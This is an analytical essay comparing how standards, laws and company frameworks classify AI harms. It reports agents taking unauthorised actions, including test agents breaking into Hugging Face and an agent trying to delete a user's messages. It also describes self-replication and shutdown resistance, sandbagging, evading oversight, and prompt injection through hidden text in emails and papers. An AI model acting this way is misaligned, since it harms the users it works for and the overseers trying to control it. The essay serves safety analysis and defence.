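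Public comments gave the security view a good deal of support. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026), published as NIST AI 800-5, reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats is holding back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting to agents. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

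Some of this agreement was to be expected, because CAISI had especially invited developers, deployers and computer security researchers to respond, and had asked them, in one of its priority questions, to name threats unique to agents. People who thought agents raised no new problems had little reason to respond. The view that old principles need adapting is more informative, because CAISI had asked an open question about which existing practices might not be appropriate, and a security specialist could easily have replied that all of them were appropriate.

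### Where an instruction came from

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the companies that build the most capable models, calls an agent's misbehaviour "rogue action" and names prompt injection as one of its core drivers. On this usage, the agent that obeyed the parcel notice and an agent that leaked mail on its own initiative both took rogue actions. This makes sense for someone monitoring an agent in real time, because the alarm should go off when 4,000 messages start going out, before anyone knows why.

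US agencies have since decided the opposite. In 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity and infrastructure protection agency, CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. CAISI took part under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's stated or implied limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it, so an agent that follows an attacker's hidden prompt is not taking an uninstructed action.

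The result is almost the reverse of the 2025 taxonomy. The misread request, which Vassilev and colleagues exclude, could be a control incident if sending a whole mailbox is significant and Anna's firm had at least an implicit rule against it. The parcel notice, their textbook example, is not a control incident. Neither is the stalker's order, because he directed the agent himself.

NIST, NSA and CISA say that in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble, while in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. But a control incident may not be a cybersecurity incident, for example when an agent makes payments nobody authorised, contacts outsiders or moves machinery.

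The recommended measures come largely from ordinary cybersecurity. Operators should give an agent only the access it needs for its task (least privilege), let it reach only approved network addresses, keep evidence, rehearse their response to incidents and be able to shut the agent down quickly. A few measures are unusual in ordinary cybersecurity. For example, operators should pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy its own model, and should restrict communication between agents so that they cannot coordinate without permission. They should also expect agents to find and exploit weak points in the security around them, as an attacker would.

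So the agencies use security methods to deal with a misbehaving model, but distinguish misbehavior from attacks when they define incidents. Anna's firm could limit the agent's access without knowing what might go wrong, but to decide whether it had a control incident to report, it would first need to know whether someone had instructed the agent.

A month later, NIST used the broadest heading of all. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. The report covers attacks on AI systems together with harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so all three of Anna's stories would belong in it. An incident team probably needs a heading this broad because it will be called in all three cases. Deciding afterwards which duties fall to the developer, the deployer and the user is harder, and NIST lists that as future work.

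### Standards, threat lists and one law

Other AI security texts, which are growing in number, agree far more on the parcel notice than on the other two cases.

Three publications start from threats to the AI system. MITRE ATLAS, which the American nonprofit MITRE updates continually, is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques adversaries use against AI. It includes prompt injection and data poisoning but leaves out mistakes that nobody provoked. ETSI EN 304 223, which the European standards body ETSI published around the turn of 2026, sets baseline security requirements for an AI system from its design to its retirement. It contains much less about what a legitimate user does with a working system. ISO/IEC 27090, which circulated as a draft international standard in 2025, gives organisations guidance on security threats and failures specific to AI systems, but omits deliberate harm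 done with a system that works as intended.

OWASP's top-ten list for agents, in use since December 2025, is wider, with entries ranging from the hijacking of an agent's goals to "rogue agents". Its entry on tool misuse includes cases where the instructions were merely ambiguous, so the list covers both the parcel notice and the misread request. It has no entry for an authorised person who openly gives a harmful order.

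The Cyber AI Profile, an adaptation of NIST's general cybersecurity framework, is the only one of these texts that covers both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. Its three parts deal with securing an organisation's AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. The third part covers misuse, but only from the victim's side. For example, it applies to a power company preparing for AI-written fraud emails, but the profile does not address who should have kept the fraudsters from using the chatbot. None of the parts covers harm that an organisation's own users do to outsiders. NIST (2026) presented the profile as a preliminary draft at a workshop in January.

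Unlike the others, Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Robustness means that a system should cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Security means that it should resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance, including through data poisoning and manipulated inputs. The article therefore covers both model failure and system attacks, but under separate requirements. The security requirement does not cover the stalker, because he is an authorised user. Under a July 2026 amendment, the obligations for high-risk systems do not begin to apply until December 2027.

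In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that summer the U.S. AI Safety Institute became CAISI. The British government said that its institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Most of the serious risks it listed are misuse. In the British institute's name, "security" means protecting the country and its people from those who would use AI against them, whereas in the standards it mostly means protecting an AI system and its owner.

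### Assume that the model will misbehave

Rescorla gives the best reason for treating attacks and failures alike. He thinks people who build agents should assume the model will misbehave, whether or not someone is attacking it, and limit the damage it can do.

His argument begins with the unpredictability of AI models. Programmers write explicit rules for ordinary software, and despite their errors it mostly does what they expect. Developers train a model to behave in certain ways, but nobody can reliably predict what it will do with a new input, even one very similar to those it was trained on. It may also give different answers to the same question. An attacker makes this worse by looking for inputs that cause trouble, but he is exploiting an existing weakness.

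Whether the cause is misuse, model failure or an attack, an agent always does harm through a tool request that the surrounding software carries out. A Meta employee who worked on AI safety gave an agent access to her messages, and it tried to delete all of them, with no attacker involved. An attacker's hidden prompt could have produced exactly the same request, and the software could not have told the two cases apart.

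Rescorla thinks better models alone will not close this route. Researchers keep breaking the proposed defences against prompt injection, and there are reasons to think that no complete defence is possible with present designs. Builders also can't rely on users to give clear instructions, since even lawyers and programmers, who train for years to write precisely, still fail to do so. The remaining safeguard is to control the model's permissions. A builder should treat the model as "maximally malicious" and ask what it could do with its tools, because those tools set the main limit on the damage.

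Suppose the builder of Anna's agent had followed this advice. The agent can read her inbox, but it has no general power to forward mail. Before a message leaves the firm, a separate program checks the recipient against a list of approved addresses and allows at most ten messages. Nothing the model writes can change these rules. The attack in the parcel notice fails because the thief's address isn't on the list. The auditor's address may well be on it, but she gets ten emails instead of three years of them. The builder didn't have to decide which of the two events was more likely, or whether the model that sent everything had misinterpreted Anna's request or interpreted it correctly and sent everything anyway.

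Other work supports the argument. Vassilev and colleagues, who wrote only about attacks, had already advised designers to assume that a model "can and will produce malicious output" if malicious people can access it. They mention using several models with different permissions, or letting a model handle untrustworthy material only through a narrow, well-defined interface. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously. An organisation that works this way has accepted that no test before release will establish that a system is safe.

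Rescorla concedes that the approach has a drawback. Agents are useful because they can act, and every tool that makes one more useful also makes it more dangerous. If Anna has to send a client forty documents, the limit of ten will annoy her, and she will ask somebody to raise it. Assuming a maximally malicious model also leads to stronger defences than mistakes alone require. A model that misreads one request in a thousand isn't trying to get around the list of addresses, so a simple "send 4,000 messages?" might catch most of its errors with far less disruption. The firm uses the stronger defence because it cannot know in advance that it will face only mistakes.

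Limits on tools also don't prevent harm from what a model writes. In 2025 a researcher found hidden instructions in 18 scientific papers telling any AI reviewer to give only a positive review. An AI reviewer that obeys uses no tool and exceeds no permission, which is why Rescorla calls this type of defence "at best a partial solution". Similarly, if a letter from Anna's landlord contained hidden text asking for a reassuring tone, her agent's summary could keep her from learning until too late that he had given her notice. Limits on tools also wouldn't stop a chatbot from giving wrong medical advice, even with no attacker involved. Assuming the worst of the model therefore works much better for what agents do than for what they write, unless the user is prepared to distrust every sentence.

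### When the user is the danger

The argument for damage limits assumes that the operator wants less damage. Anna's firm does when it faces a thief or a clumsy model, but the stalker doesn't. He runs the firm's email, so he may also maintain the list of approved addresses, in which case he can add his own. If somebody else maintains the list, he has a harder time, and he can be classified under the security view as an insider who abuses his access, a threat security departments have long dealt with. Anna's letters were in the firm's care, and the firm failed to keep them confidential.

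That defence fails when the victim is an outsider. Suppose a salesman at the firm has the agent write to pensioners, in his name and from his own account, offering them shares in a company that doesn't exist. The agent sends twenty letters a day, well within its permissions. The pensioners lose their savings, but the three properties that computer security protects are intact, because none of the firm's secrets leak, its data stay correct and its service stays up.

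Real frauds follow this pattern. Rescorla mentions a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs after criminals cloned his business partner's voice, and a mother who paid $15,000 because of a fake that portrayed her daughter as being in legal trouble. The criminals only needed a working voice-cloning system and didn't have to break into one.

Rescorla counts malicious users among security issues because he classes any issue with a malicious party as one of security. But he does not apply his main remedy, telling the operator to restrict the model, to them. He introduces his chapter on agents by contrasting it with the earlier cases, from fake explicit images to weapons, in which the operator may be the one doing wrong. With agents, he is concerned about behaviour "adverse to the interests of the operator", and his remedy makes sense only in that case.

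US law already defines a cybersecurity incident more broadly. The definition, which NIST, NSA and CISA quote, covers threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but also any violation of law, security policies or "acceptable use policies". Read literally, it includes the salesman's letters, because fraud is illegal and the firm presumably forbids it. But classifying the letters this way doesn't help the security department detect them, since an honest salesman's twenty letters would leave the same entries in the log.

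A better reply is that the model's provider is an owner too. If the agent runs on a model that a large company hosts, that company can forbid fraud, train the model to refuse it, watch for suspicious use and close offenders' accounts. A user who gets around these measures has defeated the provider's security, which is the idea behind "misuse enablement" in the NIST taxonomy. This reply holds only as far as the provider's control extends. Rescorla judges such measures modestly effective for hosted models, in a continuing contest between those who build them and those who break them. They fail when a criminal downloads an open model and runs it on his own computer, where he can leave out the provider's filters and train away the refusals. He is then the owner, operator and user, so following AI security standards would mainly protect his operation from other criminals.

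Rescorla recommends measures outside the AI system for such users. Maintainers can repair vulnerable software before attackers find the flaws, governments can restrict the materials for chemical and biological weapons, and telephone companies can authenticate callers so that a cloned voice is no longer enough. This is also security work, but the people who do it protect hospitals, laboratories and telephone lines, and most will never have access to the model used to cause the harm.

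## Classifying by the harm or the dangerous ability

Before releasing a model, a developer can test what the model can do, but cannot know whether a fraudster will download it, a thief will copy it or the model will act against its instructions. Many companies that build the most capable models therefore start with the disasters they fear, such as an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack on a power grid, and ask whether a model could cause them.

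If an AI model helps to make a virus that kills thousands of people, the harm is the same whether a terrorist asked for the help, a spy stole the model first, or the model ordered the materials in pursuit of its own aim. A model that can't help to make such a virus doesn't pose this risk in any of the three cases. By December 2025 twelve developers had published policies for risks of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The elements these policies share include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards.

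### Four company frameworks

The current versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* all start from harms or abilities, but they introduce the cause at different points.

| Company | Version | Risk areas | Misuse and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
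| OpenAI | 2, April 15, 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Same categories, separate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | Separate tracks, though the second also covers some misuse |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage; automated research (as listed in version 3.0) | Separate thresholds, except for automated research |
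| Meta | 2, apparently April 2026 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Loss of control is an area of its own |

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model is rated Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

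In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for two models launched on November 17, still uses version 2's three categories.

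Google DeepMind separates the causes earlier, by placing its thresholds in tracks such as misuse and misalignment. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the misuse track, for example, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1 introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One of these, in the misalignment track, covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control".

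A model that reaches a misuse threshold needs deployment safeguards only before Google releases it outside the company. A model that reaches a research or misalignment threshold also needs them before high-risk internal use, because a misaligned model can do damage even if nobody outside Google uses it.

Anthropic's policy used to tie abilities to safeguards more strictly. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version required a set of safeguards for each level of ability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 (February 2026) reorganised the policy around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap for the company and published risk reports, some of which outsiders review.

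Version 3.0 still has thresholds. Two concern weapons: helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and helping better-equipped groups make new and far deadlier ones. Another concerns AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research in key fields. The sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. It therefore depends on a model's use and access as well as its ability, so the same model could cross it at one company but not at another.

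Meta's first framework, of February 2025, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning one that would not be possible without the model, and no safeguard could reduce the risk enough. If the model gave significant help but did not uniquely enable the catastrophe, Meta would not release it. The second version adds loss of control, so the framework now also covers disasters that nobody intends.

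### One category for several causes

OpenAI also lists "research categories", abilities that it studies but does not yet measure against thresholds. One of these, autonomous replication and adaptation, covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and break the law in ways that together cause severe harm, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative".

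If a model spreads copies of itself across the internet because a criminal ordered it to, that is misuse, but if it does so to avoid being switched off, against the wishes of everyone involved, that is misalignment. OpenAI puts both in one category. This is reasonable for testing, because an evaluator can give a model access to a few servers and see whether it can copy itself. It is also reasonable for emergencies, since arresting the criminal would not delete the copies. The single category is less helpful for prevention, because training a model to refuse such orders may stop the criminal but doesn't apply to a model that acts without orders. The only response OpenAI lists for this category is to promote it to a tracked one.

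Google DeepMind's research track is similarly broad. The company says that a model's ability to do the work of an AI research team can lead to severe harm through misalignment, misuse or structural risks. For example, a thief could use such a model to build more dangerous models, or a misaligned model could build them on its own. The misuse track also includes harm that people do with stolen models, although the theft itself is a system attack.

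### Official lists of harms

These company policies have influenced the law. GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Companies now have to show that their categories satisfy the official ones, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice.

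The EU code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, for the most capable models, names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These are outcomes that can have several causes. For example, the first includes accidents as well as attacks.

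The code separately lists three groups of risk sources. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding software flaws, copying itself or evading oversight. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as acting against human intent, making things up or discriminating. The third group covers the model's circumstances, including its access to tools, how easily someone could steal it or remove its safeguards, and how many malicious people might want to use it.

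With two lists, a provider can combine an outcome with a source. Cyber offence, for example, calls for better protection of the model if the model was stolen, and for better training if it ignored its instructions. The code therefore keeps information that a single list of harms would lose, but it also gives providers many combinations to examine.

Organizations that classify by harm can disagree about which harms to include. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, and now deals with it through usage rules and investigations. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory. The EU code requires every signatory to assess the risk of manipulation, as it does the risk of nuclear weapons.

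California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $2 billion could therefore count as catastrophic in California but fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

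Besides the numbers, the definition requires the model to have done at least one of three things. It could have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evaded the control of its developer or user. It could also have acted without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

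The condition about oversight makes the classification depend on the cause as well as the harm. The definition covers a model that attacks a bank on its own initiative, and probably also one that a criminal gives a single order and then leaves unsupervised. But a hacker who directs the model at every step seems to fall outside the definition, even if the bank loses just as much money. For weapons, expert-level help is enough to meet the definition, however closely a person supervises the model.

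NIST's Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1, published in July 2024, has no such minimum. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including help with weapons, confabulation (confidently stated falsehoods), harmful bias, environmental damage and infringement of intellectual property. The leak of Anna's mailbox would come under data privacy whichever story was true, though it is far too small to count under the company frameworks or California's rules.

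The profile's information security category covers both AI that makes hacking easier, which is misuse, and attacks on AI systems themselves, such as prompt injection and data poisoning. Homeland Security treated these as separate causes. A power company worried about AI-written malware and a software firm worried about attacks on its own chatbot would look under the same heading, though they need different help. Some of the twelve categories are not harms. For example, "Value chain and component integration" concerns bought-in data, models and software, which can lead to almost any of the other eleven.

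### Testing before anyone knows the culprit

Hoffmann could derive her six mechanisms from hundreds of incidents because societies survive harms such as a miscalculated benefit or a faked voice. The worst harms, such as an engineered pandemic, are too severe to study this way. A developer needs to recognise the danger before the first case, and one thing it can measure in advance is a model's abilities.

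OpenAI's tests for biological weapons, for example, cover five stages: forming the idea, acquiring materials, growing the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it. Testers check whether the model can supply critical information at each stage, such as how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best tools available, so the result depends very little on who is asking. It applies both to a terrorist who uses a jailbreak and to someone who steals the model and trains it not to refuse. The result also indicates the most a misaligned model could do, since a model can't carry out a plan that is beyond its abilities.

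A low score is therefore useful, because one set of tests replaces separate inquiries into who might misuse the model, who might steal it and what aims it might have. If a model reaches none of Google DeepMind's thresholds, the company considers its risk acceptable without those inquiries.

However, the conclusion is only as reliable as the tests. OpenAI treats any one-off test result as a lower bound on a model's ability, because someone may later find a way to make the model perform better. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels for a similar reason. OpenAI also studies sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. If a misaligned model fails a test on purpose, the developer cannot measure its ability without first knowing something about its aims.

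Some thresholds are also hard to test in advance. A model reaches one of Google DeepMind's research levels when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google can observe this before public release, but only after its own researchers have used the model.

A model can also do harm while it is being tested. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model involved had not been released, so a rule that applied only at release would not yet have covered it.

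A low score has also become harder to get. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Its two GPT-6.2 models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical abilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI now has to rely on safeguards in those categories because it can no longer rely on its models being unable to cause severe harm.

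### From a threshold to a safeguard

A high score on a test of dangerous abilities shows that a model needs safeguards, but not which ones. Two models might be equally good at hacking and need different ones. A model that reliably refuses criminals but breaks rules when a task gets difficult needs more training to respect limits. A model that respects every rule but helps anyone who asks needs stronger refusals or stricter checks on its users. If either is easy to steal, its developer also has to protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Critics add that thresholds focus on the model and neglect the system around it.

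Defenders of the frameworks can reply that the score is only the first step. OpenAI then identifies how a particular deployment could lead to severe harm and chooses safeguards for each route. It can counter malicious users by training the model to refuse, monitoring use, or restricting access to people it trusts. If the risk is a misaligned model, OpenAI can improve the training, supervise the model's actions, or limit its tools and permissions. Separate security controls protect against intruders and thieves.

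Cybersecurity is a good test of this reply because OpenAI has carried the category through from defining a Critical threshold to releasing a model. At High, the framework requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

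OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On September 1, it confirmed that Astra had reached that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of the test material might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

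None of these results showed who would use the skill to cause harm. OpenAI therefore considered two routes to severe harm, malicious people using Astra and Astra taking unauthorised actions, and tested its safeguards for each. In a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered risky, and at first limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

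OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra for unauthorised actions by giving them some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It set traps around the tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without the safeguards used in production, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI still added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it. It had already strengthened the encryption and protection of model weights.

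The reply therefore holds in this case. OpenAI had separate reasons for screening users, retraining the model and securing the weights. It used the ability score to decide how strong the safeguards had to be, and a classification by cause to decide which ones to build. A company with only a list of harms could not have decided which safeguards to build.

OpenAI also took that step late. In 2025 it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework when Astra reached that level, so it had to work out Critical safeguards for a model that already existed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Smaller-scale training continued. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing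 power as the work it monitored. It is debatable whether this was the halt the framework requires, since at that point OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed another weakness in OpenAI's framework, which did not clearly require safeguards against misalignment during testing, where the harm began. At High, it required them only for large-scale internal deployment, and the agents were taking a test. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it was then using in production would have prevented the break-in.

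The safeguards required also depend on which threshold a model crosses. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the 2025 version because only the cyber category triggers one kind of safeguard, listed in OpenAI's table of thresholds as safeguards against misalignment. A model that reaches High for AI self-improvement needs only security controls, even though OpenAI's stated worry about this category includes losing human control. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High for self-improvement, but it needs misalignment safeguards because of its hacking ability. OpenAI partly addresses this gap in its research categories, where it says it may require a report on misalignment for models that can carry out long harmful tasks without human direction.

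Google DeepMind has the opposite difficulty because it treats cyber ability as a misuse risk. A model that crosses this threshold needs safeguards against malicious users, but safeguards against the model's own aims depend on other tests, such as the one for stealth and situational awareness. A model that is excellent at hacking but makes no effort to hide might avoid triggering those safeguards and still break into another company's computers to finish a task.

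Neither company has a separate category for hijacked agents. OpenAI's framework covers models that cause severe harm autonomously, "whether due to misalignment or subversion by an adversary", so an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden text falls under the same heading as one that pursues its own aim. Restricting the agent's permissions helps in both cases. But the traps OpenAI set for Astra contained no outside attacker, so avoiding them is weak evidence that the model would resist one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates the two problems, covering prompt injection alongside jailbreaks in a chapter on robustness and misaligned behaviour in another chapter.

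## Judging the whole system instead of the model

OpenAI could measure Astra's hacking skills without knowing who would use them or where. Safety engineers from older industries would accept the measurement but doubt that it shows much about safety. In their view, harm comes from a product together with the people who run it and the institutions that supervise them, so sorting harms into misuse, model failure and system attacks is too narrow. The stalker got Anna's mail because the agent obeyed him, but also because her firm had given one man access to every mailbox and nobody checked what he did with it.

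### Safety as a property of the whole system

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the source of the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", supports this view. The current edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, "based on the current values of society". A product can therefore be safe and still hurt people, as kitchen knives do. The guide advises standards writers to say "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers may take "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

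Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the stronger claim in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is "a system property, not a component property". An engineer can test a valve on its own to find out how reliably it meets its specification, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it. A gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert.

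A system can also do harm when every part works as specified. When the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during its descent, they gave off stray signals, which was normal. The software treated these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact.

People can cause the same kind of accident. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked had left early to keep the ship on schedule, and the captain had no warning light and couldn't see the doors. A sister ship had once made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived safely, partly because open doors alone were not enough to sink such a ship. Punishing the crewman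 would not have fixed most of these weaknesses.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers identify the states a system must never enter, such as a ferry at sea with open doors, and impose constraints to prevent them. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she distinguishes the events of an accident from the conditions that led directly to them (such as a badly designed valve) and from the systemic reasons for those conditions (such as complacency or pressure to produce). She expects correcting the systemic reasons to help most, because they contribute to many different accidents.

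One constraint for Anna's firm might be that private letters never leave without the consent of the person they concern. All three leaks violate it, and Leveson would ask why nobody had enforced it. Perhaps the firm bought the agent in a hurry and put nobody in charge of its permissions. Hoffmann classifies some such weaknesses as integration harm or failures of human oversight, but Leveson would look for weaknesses like these behind every accident.

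Leveson's approach resembles Rescorla's advice to limit what an agent can do, but it also covers victims outside the firm. In the case of the salesman who defrauds pensioners, an analyst of the whole system could include the pensioners and their bank, which might stop the payments. In her lecture slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson includes intentional losses in safety as well as accidents.

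### Singhal's case against the company frameworks

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, applies this thinking to the frameworks in which AI companies set capability thresholds. He first traces a model's judgement to the people who wrote the text it learned from, those who ranked its answers during training, and the company staff who wrote the principles it is supposed to follow. Other people chose the thresholds at which it needs more safeguards. Singhal compares the model to a speed bump, borrowing the example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. The bump keeps slowing cars after the engineer who wanted them to slow down has left. A trained model also carries out the judgement of absent people, although training may change that judgement in ways none of them expected.

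Singhal says that a model "goes rogue" when it crosses a limit, but that people drew the limit and another company might have allowed the same behaviour. Crossing it reveals a situation that those people did not foresee. An incident report that names only the model leaves out whoever set the limits, connected the tools or wrote the prompt. Singhal finds the same omission in OpenAI's category for models that copy themselves, with or without an order, because the description leaves out the person who gives the order.

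His next step is to ask whether keeping a model within its limits makes anyone safe. He compares safety and security on three points:

- **Reference:** Engineers measure safety against the risk a society will tolerate, and security against a policy that the system's owner writes.
- **Scope:** Safety concerns the whole system, including its users and their foreseeable misuse. Security concerns the boundaries in the policy, which often surround a single component.
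- **End state:** Work on safety can stop, at least for a time, when the remaining risk is tolerable. Security against an opponent who adapts has no such resting point, so the owner has to choose one.

Singhal concludes that the frameworks provide security by these tests. Developers write the thresholds, build the safeguards around the model and judge whether they are good enough. Meta promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable. The "conscience fallacy" in his title is the belief that a system is safe because its most visible component has a built-in conscience.

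Singhal's best point is the one about reference. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher than the one in California's law, so a company's threshold can differ greatly from one set by elected representatives. But ISO/IEC Guide 51 is more favorable to companies than Singhal suggests. It allows manufacturers to assess the risks of their own products and lists cost effectiveness among the factors that determine what is tolerable. It puts making the product's own design safer ahead of adding guards or instructing users, because guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. Training a model not to attack other computers seems to be a design measure of this kind, though it is less dependable than removing a sharp edge from a physical product.

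Safety and security differ less clearly in their end state. ISO/IEC tells standards writers to review the tolerable level of risk as technology improves, so the stopping point for safety moves too. Singhal also relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call that conclusion too pessimistic. They say Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity. Designers can also remove hazards or simplify the system. For example, an agent with no forwarding tool is simpler than one with a forwarding tool and three filters, and it can't forward Anna's mailbox.

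Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reject the "rogue" label for a different reason. They think the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face lacked the human ability to step back from a plan when events show that it no longer makes sense, and they consider the break-in closer to a mistake than to misalignment. Unlike Singhal, who looks for the people behind the model, they still explain the break-in by what the model can and cannot do.

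### What a model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. A phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask her to open an attachment. Nothing in the text is malicious, because the harm is in the attachment, which the model had no access to when it wrote the email. A developer could stop the model from writing such emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as in email scanners. They also want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses, since a developer has little reason to look for a danger it cannot fix.

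They limit the claim mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce whatever the context.

Part of the essay is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that OpenAI's study of biological threats had tested only whether a model helped people find information, and not whether it helped with the laboratory work, which was the hard part. OpenAI's tests now include questions about laboratory work. The phishing example is also weaker when one agent writes the email and builds the fake login page, because that agent has access to both parts of the fraud, though a careful criminal can still give the two jobs to different models.

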